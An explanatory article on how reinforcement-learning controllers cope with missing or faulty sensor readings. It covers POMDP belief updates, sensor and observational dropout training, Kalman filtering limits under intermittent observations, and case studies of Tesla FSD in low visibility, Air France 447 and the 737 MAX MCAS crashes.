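# Training reinforcement learning controllers to cope with missing sensor data

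## What happens inside a learned controller when a sensor reading is missing?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use it to train controllers, the programs that steer a car, fly a drone or move a robot arm based on sensor readings. A controller usually trains with every sensor working, but in use, readings from one or more sensors can stop arriving because mud covers a lens, a cable comes loose or a data link drops messages. This is called sensor loss, and it can make a controller that performed well on complete readings perform very badly. One proposed remedy is to hide some readings during training so that the controller learns to act on the rest.

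### A car that keeps its lane

Lane keeping is one of the earliest and simplest driving tasks to which researchers applied reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). It is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The state is everything about the car and the road that affects what happens next, including the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and the curve of the road. The observation is the information the sensors provide about that state. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes some lane-keeping studies that give the controller the car's true lateral position and angle, and others that give it only the image from a front-facing camera. The action is what the controller does in response. In *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025), a lane-keeping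 system with a camera and lidar (a laser range sensor), each action consists of a steering command and a speed command.

The reward is a number that scores each step. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses minus the squared distance from the lane centre, so a car half a metre off scores −0.25 and a car one metre off scores −1. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), where a real car learned to follow a lane from a single camera, the reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. Many systems add rewards for smoothness or speed to the one for position, and someone has to choose the weight of each. In *CRLLK* (2025), Gao, Singh and colleagues had the training process set those weights along with everything else.

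The policy is the learned rule that turns the controller's observations into actions. In the systems discussed here it is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose coefficients are called weights. Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99 and twenty steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 13% as much as an immediate one, which is still enough to make a policy start turning before it reaches a bend.

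Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A car's distance from the lane centre is not enough to serve as a state, because a car pointing left and a car pointing right at the same distance will be in different places a moment later. Distance, heading, speed and the shape of the road together come much closer. When the assumption holds and the controller observes the full state, the best action depends only on that state, so the controller needs no memory.

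### What changes when a reading disappears

If the reading of lateral position stops arriving, a car 40 cm left of centre and a car 40 cm right of centre, both pointing straight ahead, produce the same observation. The first should steer right and the second left. A policy that acts only on the current observation has to issue the same command in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, no matter how long it trained.

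The appropriate model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the controller receives only part of the true state. A POMDP extends the earlier ingredients with a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a special case that fits sensor loss closely. Each feature of the state arrives either exactly right or as the symbol ⊥, meaning "missing", and a probability rule determines which features go missing when. The paper also describes each observation by a row of ones and zeros that records which features arrived. Such a row is called a mask indicator when the policy receives it as an extra input.

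In a POMDP, past readings can help the controller estimate the current state. If the last position reading, half a second ago, put the car 40 cm to the left, the car is probably still on the left. A controller can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states, and act on it. A second sensor may also supply the same information, in which case losing the first has little effect. Some lost readings do not change the choice of action at all, a case that *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) allows for.

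Part of the damage from sensor loss comes from missing information, which would hamper any controller. The rest comes from how the particular network responds to the missing reading, and training can influence that part far more.

### Why a network mishandles an empty input

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and needs a number for each one to compute its output. *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reviewed the usual designs and found that none defined what should happen if an input was missing. In practice, software fills the gap, often with a zero or the last value that arrived. Filling a gap with a fixed or predicted value is called imputation.

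A zero is rarely neutral. In a slot for distance from the lane centre, zero means that the car is perfectly centred. A very simple policy shows the consequences. Take a car on a straight road at 20 metres per second, whose rate of turn, in radians per second, is

turn = −0.02 × offset − 1.2 × heading,

with the offset in metres and the heading in radians, both positive to the left. With both readings intact, this rule brings a car that is half a metre off back to the centre within a few seconds. If the offset reading turns to zero, the second term still straightens the car, but nothing pulls it back to the middle. It drives on parallel to the lane at whatever distance it happened to reach, and each gust of wind adds to the error. If the heading reading turns to zero, the damping disappears, and the car swings from half a metre left to half a metre right and back about every ten seconds. Any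 delay in the steering makes the swings grow. The same fault, one zero in one slot, produces two quite different kinds of bad driving.

An engineer can work out the damage on paper for a rule this short, but not readily for a network with thousands of weights. Training shaped those weights only for the combinations of readings that occurred in training, and a zero among otherwise normal readings may be a combination that never occurred. To test how unusual such inputs look, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, took recordings of a trained policy landing a simulated spacecraft and randomly set some of its eight readings to zero. The best of their eight detectors scored 0.998 at separating the altered observations from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that zeroed readings lie far outside the policy's experience, where, as they point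 out, training gives no assurance of sensible behaviour. The experiment does not show how badly the craft would have flown, because they altered the recordings afterwards.

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) measures how much performance drops when an input is missing. The policies controlled simulated robot arms and learned by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, but a missing input causes the network much the same difficulty in both cases. They received colour images and depth images, which record the distance to each point. When the researchers replaced the depth image with a blank one in which every pixel held the same typical distance, success on a cube-grasping task fell 25 to 42 percentage points below that of policies that had never had a depth camera. Losing the depth information alone should have lowered success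 only to roughly the level of those depth-free policies. Rasool and colleagues suggest that the rest of the drop, about three quarters of the total, may reflect the unfamiliar input.

Losing only 2% of the depth values still cut success by 11 to 28 points, even though a mask indicator marked every gap. These policies had trained on complete depth, so no marks had appeared during training. A mask indicator can help only if the policy learns to use it in training.

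### Dependence on one sensor

Another possible explanation for the robot-arm result is that a policy trained with good depth images learns less from its colour cameras. It would then perform worse without depth than a policy trained on colour alone.

This kind of dependence arises easily. For example, the lane-keeping car might measure its offset with both a camera and a lidar that always agree during training. The policy can put the whole coefficient of 0.02 on the camera or 0.01 on each sensor, and the car will drive identically as long as both sensors work. The return is also identical, so maximising return does not favour either policy. If the camera reading then drops to zero, the policy that uses only the camera stops correcting the offset, while the policy that uses both sensors corrects at half strength and returns to the centre more slowly.

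*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) describes a learned controller's "acute dependence on a subset of sensors". In *Air Learning* (2019), researchers removed a simulated drone's inputs one at a time. Without its depth image, the drone failed to reach its destination among fixed obstacles. Without the position of its goal, it still wandered into the goal 42 times out of 100. Removing the velocity reading had the least effect. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a drone that cannot measure distance will have trouble with obstacles. Removing an input therefore cannot separate how much the task requires that sensor from how much the policy has learned to rely on it.

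*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared two kinds of policy in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, while blocking the readings for engine speed and for position across the track. With a 50% chance of blocking, the neural network crashed after 21 metres on one track and 71 on another. A policy written as a short, readable program lasted 1,976 and 1,477 metres. The two sensors were chosen because the programs depended heavily on them, so the choice did not favour the programs. At 90% blocking, the programs also crashed within 300 metres. The two kinds of policy differ in more than one respect, so the result does not isolate a cause, but missing information alone seems unlikely to explain why the network crashed after 21 metres.

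### Kinds of failure

How much a controller suffers depends on how long the readings are gone, how many sensors fail, and whether anything signals the fault.

The mildest case is one dropped frame, in which the whole observation is missing for a single step. *MEMBOT* (2025), a study of robot manipulation, models this by letting each observation arrive with a fixed probability and attaching a flag that records whether it arrived. At twenty observations a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers only one metre during a dropped frame, so repeating the previous steering command is normally enough.

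A burst failure lasts for many consecutive steps. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated bursts by letting each road sensor switch at random between a working state and a failed state. In one scenario, about 16% of the readings were missing, and a failure lasted 20 steps on average. If each reading had been missing independently at the same rate, the average gap would have been only 1.2 steps. In 20 steps, the car would travel 20 metres without data, far enough for a bend to begin.

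When one sensor fails, the others keep working, possibly for the rest of the journey. The traffic-signal study also tested this case, with one sensor stuck at zero for two hours. Across the study's failure tests, controllers trained without failures became very unreliable. If all the sensors fail, the policy has only its memory and what it can predict from its own actions. Prediction may keep a car on a straight road for a while, but the policy cannot detect a gust of wind or a braking lorry.

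A silent fault occurs when a sensor delivers wrong or degraded readings and nothing flags them as faulty. This can be worse than a reading that is flagged as missing. Suppose the offset reading in the simple lane-keeping rule freezes at 20 cm to the left. The policy keeps steering right to correct an error that may no longer exist, and the car drifts sideways by a metre every 15 seconds. If the reading were replaced with zero, the car would at least settle parallel to the lane. Silent faults can also be hard to detect. When Mittag and colleagues replaced current readings with ones from up to ten steps earlier, each value looked normal by itself, so detectors that judge each observation separately had no abnormal value to detect.

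Detecting a bad sensor does not guarantee that a controller can cope with it, either. In *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020), a robot had to insert a peg into a hole. One baseline method tried to compensate for corrupted inputs, but its success rate fell from 100% to 8.7% with a corrupted image and to 0.7% with corrupted depth.

### The proposal for cars and autopilots

If a policy fails because its training never included missing readings, an obvious response is to include some. Methods that do this are named after dropout, a standard technique for training neural networks. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero at each training update, which discourages the network from depending on any particular unit. All the units are active when the trained network is used. Sensor dropout applies the idea to inputs by hiding all the readings from randomly chosen sensors,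 and observational dropout hides the whole observation at randomly chosen moments.

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) introduced observational dropout in a Google Brain paper, *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. They wanted to find out whether a controller that had to fill in missing observations itself would develop a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next observation from the last observation and action. They tested this on simple simulated tasks, including a car-racing game. They expected the restriction to make the controller worse at its task, and they made no proposal about faulty sensors when discussing the results.

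That proposal came from The Batch, the newsletter of the education company deeplearning.ai. Its note on the paper *Seeing the World Blindfolded* ends with the opinion that a self-driving car or an autopilot could cause a catastrophe if it relies on sensors that drop data, and that the technique "could make high-stakes RL models more robust". The Batch also calls the fault itself observational dropout, which confuses sensor failure with the training method, where readings are hidden at random on a schedule the engineer sets. The suggestion is a conjecture, since the experiments involved no real vehicle or broken sensor. A controller that copes with randomly hidden frames in a racing game may or may not cope with a camera that fails on a motorway.

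## Why does lost sensor data endanger cars and aircraft?

A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 15 metres in half a second. If its sensors deliver nothing for that half-second, a controller that takes twenty readings a second misses ten in a row. This hardly matters on an empty, straight road, because the danger depends on what changes during the gap. Suppose the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just as the data stop. After half a second, the distance between the cars has shrunk by 0.75 metres. After two seconds it has shrunk by 12 metres, and the car behind is closing at 12 metres per second. The lost distance grows with the square of the time, so one continuous gap of two seconds is much worse than four separate gaps of half a second.

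Handing control to a human also takes time. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and reach the brake travels 45 metres before the car starts to slow, and another 75 metres while braking at the same 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone, the driver needs a warning at least 120 metres, or four seconds, before the car would reach it. These figures assume a dry road and a reasonably attentive driver.

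### Cameras in fog and glare

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system behaves when its cameras cannot see properly. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 in response to four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this stage as often the last before a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Any controller that drives by camera has to deal with fog and glare, whether or not it relies on reinforcement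 learning.

Until mid-2021, Tesla used radar as well as cameras. Radar works much better than a camera in fog or dust, and low sun does not dazzle it. When Tesla began to drop the radar, it introduced software that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. Its job is harder than detecting a loose cable, because a camera pointed into the sun still delivers images on time, with a valid number in every pixel. The software has to determine from the images whether they still show the road, and if they don't, warn the driver early enough to take over.

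NHTSA's questions to Tesla give some idea of how the software does this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train two versions of the detector, and what confidence value triggers an alert. These questions imply that the detector is a trained classifier with a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car more likely to warn or brake for harmless haze, but less likely to drive on when it should have warned. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases.

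In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD hands over. In the motorway example, the system would have to recognise the poor visibility and alert the driver at least four seconds before the car reaches the obstacle.

NHTSA has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The death occurred on 28 November 2023. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, identifies the victim as a pedestrian and the car as a 2021 Model Y. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost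 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA said in July that the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to step in.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though "affected" need not mean "prevented". In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its July letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert.

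Tesla also said on its April 2025 earnings call that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, according to the summary that closed NHTSA's preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description and test results. Even if the technique works as described, it would not obviously help in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from an obstacle never reaches the camera. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to justify broader public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". The regulator has also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

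Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The July letter appears to be the latest public step, and no recall seems to have followed by early December. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. It is examining six more recent incidents, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so outsiders can check little of this.

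### Air France 447

An airliner's crew at cruising altitude has minutes to respond to a failure, compared with seconds in a car, but may need all that time to work out what has failed. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes a sequence that most likely began with ice crystals in the probes that measure airspeed.

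A Pitot probe is a tube that faces forward and measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure due to the aircraft's motion. Other sensors measure static pressure, that of the surrounding air alone. Below the speed of sound, the ratio of total pressure Pt to static pressure Ps gives the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

M = √(5 × [(Pt/Ps)^(2/7) − 1]).

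The crew of Air France flight 447 had just chosen a speed of Mach 0.8, at which total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure. When ice blocks the pitot tube, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure. If the ratio drops to 1.02, the calculated speed is Mach 0.17, although the aircraft is flying as fast as before. On flight 447, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

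The error spread to other readings. The A330's computers use the Mach number to correct the measured static pressure, from which they calculate altitude. BEA calculated that a blocked probe in these conditions would make two of the three altitude readings drop by 300 to 350 feet without any descent. Vertical speed, outside temperature and wind speed would also be wrong. If a policy took all of these as separate inputs, several would fail together.

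The aircraft had three Pitot probes, and its flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If the speeds are 275, 274 and 60 knots, the false value does no harm, but if they are 275, 100 and 60, the median itself is false. The computers therefore discard a speed that differs too much from the other two, and if the remaining two then disagree too much, they discard those as well. They also stop relying on the median if it falls by more than 30 knots in one second. These checks work well when one probe fails, but much less well when a cloud of ice crystals blocks several at once, as can happen.

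The autopilot needed at least two valid sets of air data, and at 2:10:05 UTC it disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the wing's angle to the oncoming air so far that the wing stalls (loses much of its lift). In alternate law, the pilot gets only a stall warning. The loss of reliable speed readings thus removed the autopilot and the stall protection at the same moment, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night while the captain was out of the cockpit.

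The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the stall warning was sounding continuously, but the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The crew's response to the brief fault caused the crash. BEA concluded that the crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season.

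Once the aircraft had stalled, its own motion made readings disappear again. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed 40 degrees, all the recorded speeds became invalid. The stall warning, which needs a valid angle of attack, stopped after 54 seconds although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Finding this kind of problem in a new controller takes a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it observes next, because recorded data could not reveal it.

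### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the critical sensor reading kept arriving but was wrong. Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash, after repeated trouble with the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the test after installation did not catch.

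The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used this sensor. Boeing had added MCAS to the MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

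About two minutes after take-off, the left sensor showed 18 degrees and the right one −3. MCAS responded to the 18-degree reading as Boeing had designed it to, by commanding the nose down. With a working sensor, the reading would have fallen as the nose went down, and the commands would have stopped. Instead, the reading stayed about 21 degrees too high whatever the aircraft did. After the flaps had retracted for the second time, the flight recorder logged 17 MCAS activations in just over four minutes. The crew countered each one by trimming the nose back up, which restored the conditions for another command.

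The pilots received many warnings, but none identified the faulty sensor. The left control column began to shake at take-off, which normally signals that a stall is close. The left and right displays showed different speeds and altitudes because the false angle had also corrupted those values; at one point the captain's altimeter read 340 feet and the first officer's 570. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft. The first officer therefore worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a symptom of the fault. KNKT noted that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training covered MCAS, and judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

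On the flight before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same false sensor reading, shaking column and MCAS activations. They switched off the electric drive of the tail, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely. In their report afterwards, they mentioned neither the shaking nor that they had switched off the drive.

Five months after the Lion Air crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022) quotes Ethiopia's transport minister as saying that the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off. Its false data triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. This time the sensor fault arose in flight rather than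 from faulty installation.

The inquiry's final report, Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), blamed only Boeing, and US and French investigators criticised this, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the part MCAS played, but wanted a fuller analysis of what the crew did early in the flight, after the sensor's vane had broken and before MCAS activated. Nobody disputes that a false reading activated MCAS, and the disagreement is about how much the pilots contributed.

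The second crash led to the grounding of all 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing then changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough to keep a function like MCAS from acting.

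### Missing, degraded and false readings

Air France 447 is the only one of these cases in which a controller had to do without data, and even there the data were false before they were missing. The probes delivered wrong speeds, and the computers then rejected them, which left the autopilot with, in effect, a flagged burst failure. The pilots' displays still showed false numbers. The Tesla and 737 MAX crashes involved silent faults. In the Tesla crashes, the cameras delivered degraded images, which the detector flagged late or not at all. In the 737 MAX crashes, the sensor delivered a false value that MCAS accepted.

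Training a controller on hidden readings gives it practice in acting when a reading is plainly absent. The A330's autopilot was in that position once the computers had rejected the speeds. MCAS never was, because nothing made it ignore the sensor. A trained controller in its place would first have needed to recognise that the value was false. The same applies to FSD in the crashes where its detector registered no problem.

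These accidents don't show whether the training would have helped, because no controller involved is known to have trained with hidden readings. Engineers designed the A330's autopilot and MCAS as fixed rules. Accidents are also a poor guide to how often lost data leads to disaster, because investigators rarely hear of cases where a system or its operator copes. The flight from Denpasar to Jakarta is on record mainly because the aircraft crashed the next day. NHTSA has published no figure for how often Tesla's detector warned drivers in time.

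The sensor faults alone do not explain the crashes of either aircraft type, because the outcomes also depended on people who had to take over or intervene with little idea of what had failed. Just before flight 447 lost its speed readings, it was flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. The instruments that measure attitude do not depend on the Pitot probes, so an automatic controller could have tried to hold that attitude and the existing thrust. Doing so for a minute would probably have kept the aircraft close to its original speed until the readings returned, but Airbus had designed the autopilot to disconnect instead.

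## How well can any controller act on incomplete observations?

An autopilot that held flight 447's attitude and thrust for a minute would have been relying on prediction. How long a controller can do this depends on how quickly its information goes out of date. The vehicle and its surroundings determine that rate, not the training. Results from control theory and reinforcement learning establish limits that apply to every controller, however well trained.

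### Updating a belief without a reading

Suppose a controller has to decide whether to move a car into the next lane, which is either clear or occupied. A side sensor reports the lane's state once a second. The sensor is never wrong, but its readings sometimes go missing. Each second, a clear lane has a 10% chance of becoming occupied, and an occupied lane has a 20% chance of becoming clear. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A second ago the sensor reported a clear lane, and the current reading is missing.

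To update its belief, the controller first predicts. It moves the old belief forward in time using the known probabilities:

clear: 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.9
occupied: 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.1

It then corrects the prediction in light of what it has just observed. It multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the observation is a missing reading. If readings go missing 30% of the time whether or not the lane is clear, the products are 0.27 and 0.03, and rescaling them gives 0.9 and 0.1 again. The missing reading has not changed the belief at all. In general, after action a and observation z, the new belief b′ in a state s′ is

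b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over all the states s that the system could have been in before, and ∝ means "proportional to".

If no new readings arrive, the probability that the lane is occupied rises to 17% after two seconds, 28% after five and 32% after ten. It levels off at one third, the long-run share of time the lane is occupied. By then the last reading is of almost no use in predicting whether the lane is occupied. Training cannot slow this loss of information, because it follows from how the traffic moves.

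The belief matters because it determines the action. Suppose moving into a clear lane earns 1 point, moving into an occupied one loses 5 because the car has to swerve back, and staying put earns 0. After one missing reading, moving earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, so the controller should move. With a working sensor, it would move only if the lane was clear, and would average 0.9 points. The missing reading therefore lowers the average score by half a point even under the best possible policy. After two missing readings, moving averages −0.02 points, so the best choice is to stay.

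When the whole state is missing, as it is here, the belief depends only on the last state the controller saw and the actions it has taken since. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) use this to simplify the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*. Because no new information arrives during a gap, the controller can choose a sequence of actions at each observation, follow it until the next one, and do as well as if it had chosen the actions one at a time.

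### How much loss an estimate can survive

With only two possible states, the controller's uncertainty has a ceiling. A position or an angle can be wrong by any amount, and then the error may keep growing for as long as the gap lasts. The classical theory describes this with a single number x that changes at each step according to

x(next) = a × x + random disturbance.

If a is greater than 1, any error in the estimate of x grows by the factor a at each step without a reading. A pole balanced on a moving cart behaves roughly like this, because a small tilt leads to a larger one. If a is below 1, errors shrink over time, and the estimate stays within bounds even without readings.

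The standard tool for such systems is the Kalman filter, which uses the same prediction and correction steps. Its belief is a bell curve, so it needs to store only a best estimate and the expected squared error P. If a reading is lost, P becomes a²P + Q, where Q is the variance of the random disturbance. The next reading to arrive reduces P to at most the variance of the sensor's noise.

If a = 1.2, five lost readings in a row multiply the initial squared error by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the disturbances during the gap add another 11.8 Q. At twenty readings a second, this gap lasts a quarter of a second. Over a full second without readings, the error itself, rather than its square, would grow about 38-fold.

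Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked what happens when each reading goes missing independently with the same probability p. They proved that the expected squared error stays bounded only if

p < 1/a².

For a = 1.2, the critical loss probability is 1/1.44, or about 0.69. A simple argument from Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, shows where it comes from. The chance that exactly the last j readings are missing is (1 − p)pʲ. Over those j steps, the squared error grows by a factor of a²ʲ. The average therefore contains the sum

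(1 − p) × [1 + a²p + (a²p)² + (a²p)³ + …],

which is finite only if a²p is below 1. Long gaps become rarer as j increases, but the errors at the end of them become larger, and above the threshold the errors win.

Sinopoli and colleagues also simulated a system with a = −1.25, for which the threshold is a loss probability of 0.64. With 70% of the readings missing, the error grew so large that the estimate was practically useless for control. With 60% missing, the error was about a thousand times smaller. For a system with several interacting variables, 1/a², with a as the largest growth factor, is still an upper limit on the tolerable loss probability, but the true threshold can be lower.

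This limit also applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the filter gives the smallest expected squared error possible from the readings that arrived. It does not require the loss probability, only which readings are missing. The policy's choice of commands cannot reduce this error, because in a linear system a known command shifts the true state and the estimate by the same amount. A policy with memory could at best learn to match the filter. If the filter's expected squared error grows without bound, so does the system's expected squared distance from its target.

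More frequent readings raise the threshold. If the same system delivers forty readings a second instead of twenty, the growth per step falls to √1.2, or about 1.10, and the tolerable loss rises to 83%. This holds only if the losses are still independent, which becomes less plausible as the readings get closer together.

### Why the threshold is not a safety limit

A bounded error can still be large. For a = 1.2, gaps multiply the squared error left after the last reading by an average of 1.2 when 30% of readings are missing, 2.9 at 60% and 15 at 68%, not counting disturbances. All three loss rates are below the threshold. At a loss rate of 50%, the last five readings are all missing about 3% of the time, and a gap that long may be enough for a vehicle to hit a wall.

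A car's position in its lane is a milder case than the balanced pole, because a small unknown error in heading increases the position error by about the same amount at each step rather than multiplying it by a constant factor. The average squared error then stays finite at any loss rate below 100%, but this does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

Crossing the "critical" threshold is also less drastic than it sounds. Censi pointed out that the average size of the error stays finite up to a loss probability of 1/a, which is 0.83 in the example. Between 0.69 and 0.83, the average squared error is infinite but the average size is not, because squaring gives more weight to the rare, very long gaps. Censi concluded that neither measure is obviously the right one. For a vehicle, it is probably more useful to know the chance that the error exceeds some fixed limit, such as the distance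 to the edge of the lane. This chance rises smoothly with the loss rate.

The assumption of independent losses matters more. Sinopoli and colleagues called it a simplification that later work could clearly improve on. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, studied burst failures, in which the link between sensor and estimator switches at random between working and failing. If q is the probability that a failed link recovers at the next step, the condition for a single variable becomes

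a² × (1 − q) < 1.

This condition does not depend on the overall share of readings lost. For a = 1.2, q has to be above 0.31, so the average outage must be shorter than about 3.3 steps. The traffic-signal study described earlier simulated failures that lasted 20 steps on average and removed only 16% of the readings. If the losses were independent, a 16% loss rate would be far below the 69% threshold for a = 1.2. But with 20-step outages, the expected squared error grows without bound for any a above about 1.03. The length of a sensor's outages is therefore a much better guide than its average reliability to how well a controller can do without it.

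### Why the reading is missing

In the lane-change example, the sensor failed equally often whether or not the lane was clear. Suppose instead that lorries in the next lane throw up spray, so that readings go missing 60% of the time when the lane is occupied and 10% of the time when it is clear. The prediction is still 0.9 for clear and 0.1 for occupied. Multiplying each by the chance of a missing reading gives 0.09 and 0.06. Dividing these by their sum gives a corrected belief of 60% clear and 40% occupied, so the missing reading has quadrupled the probability of a vehicle in the next lane. A controller that ignored this would calculate an expected gain of 0.4 points from moving, but would lose 1.4 on average.

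Statisticians have classified missing data by its cause since the 1970s. Wendland and colleagues bring that classification into their model of sensor loss, the missingness-MDP. Its probability rule for which features go missing in each state, called the missingness function, can be of three types:

| Type | What the chance of a missing reading depends on | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the state | A radio link drops one message in twenty, whatever the car is doing |
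| Missing at random | Only features that the controller does observe | Vibration interrupts the lidar more often at high speed, and the speed reading always arrives |
| Missing not at random | Features that the controller does not observe, possibly including the missing one | A distance sensor stops working when an obstacle is very close |

Readings are "missing at random" when the chance of losing them depends only on data the controller receives. The name is misleading, because that chance may depend heavily on the situation. The same fault can be of different types in different cars, depending on their sensors. If heavy rain blinds a camera, its readings are missing at random in a car whose rain sensor always works. In a car without a rain sensor, they are missing not at random, and the loss of the camera is evidence of rain.

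After flight 447 stalled, its speed readings were missing not at random, because the extreme angle of attack made them invalid. The missing readings were therefore evidence of a stall, but the stall warning stopped just when a belief update would have raised the probability of a stall.

When readings are missing completely at random or missing at random, a controller can update its belief without knowing the missingness function. The observation is equally likely under every state that fits it, so this probability cancels when the controller rescales its belief, as the 30% did in the lane-change example. Statisticians call such missingness ignorable.

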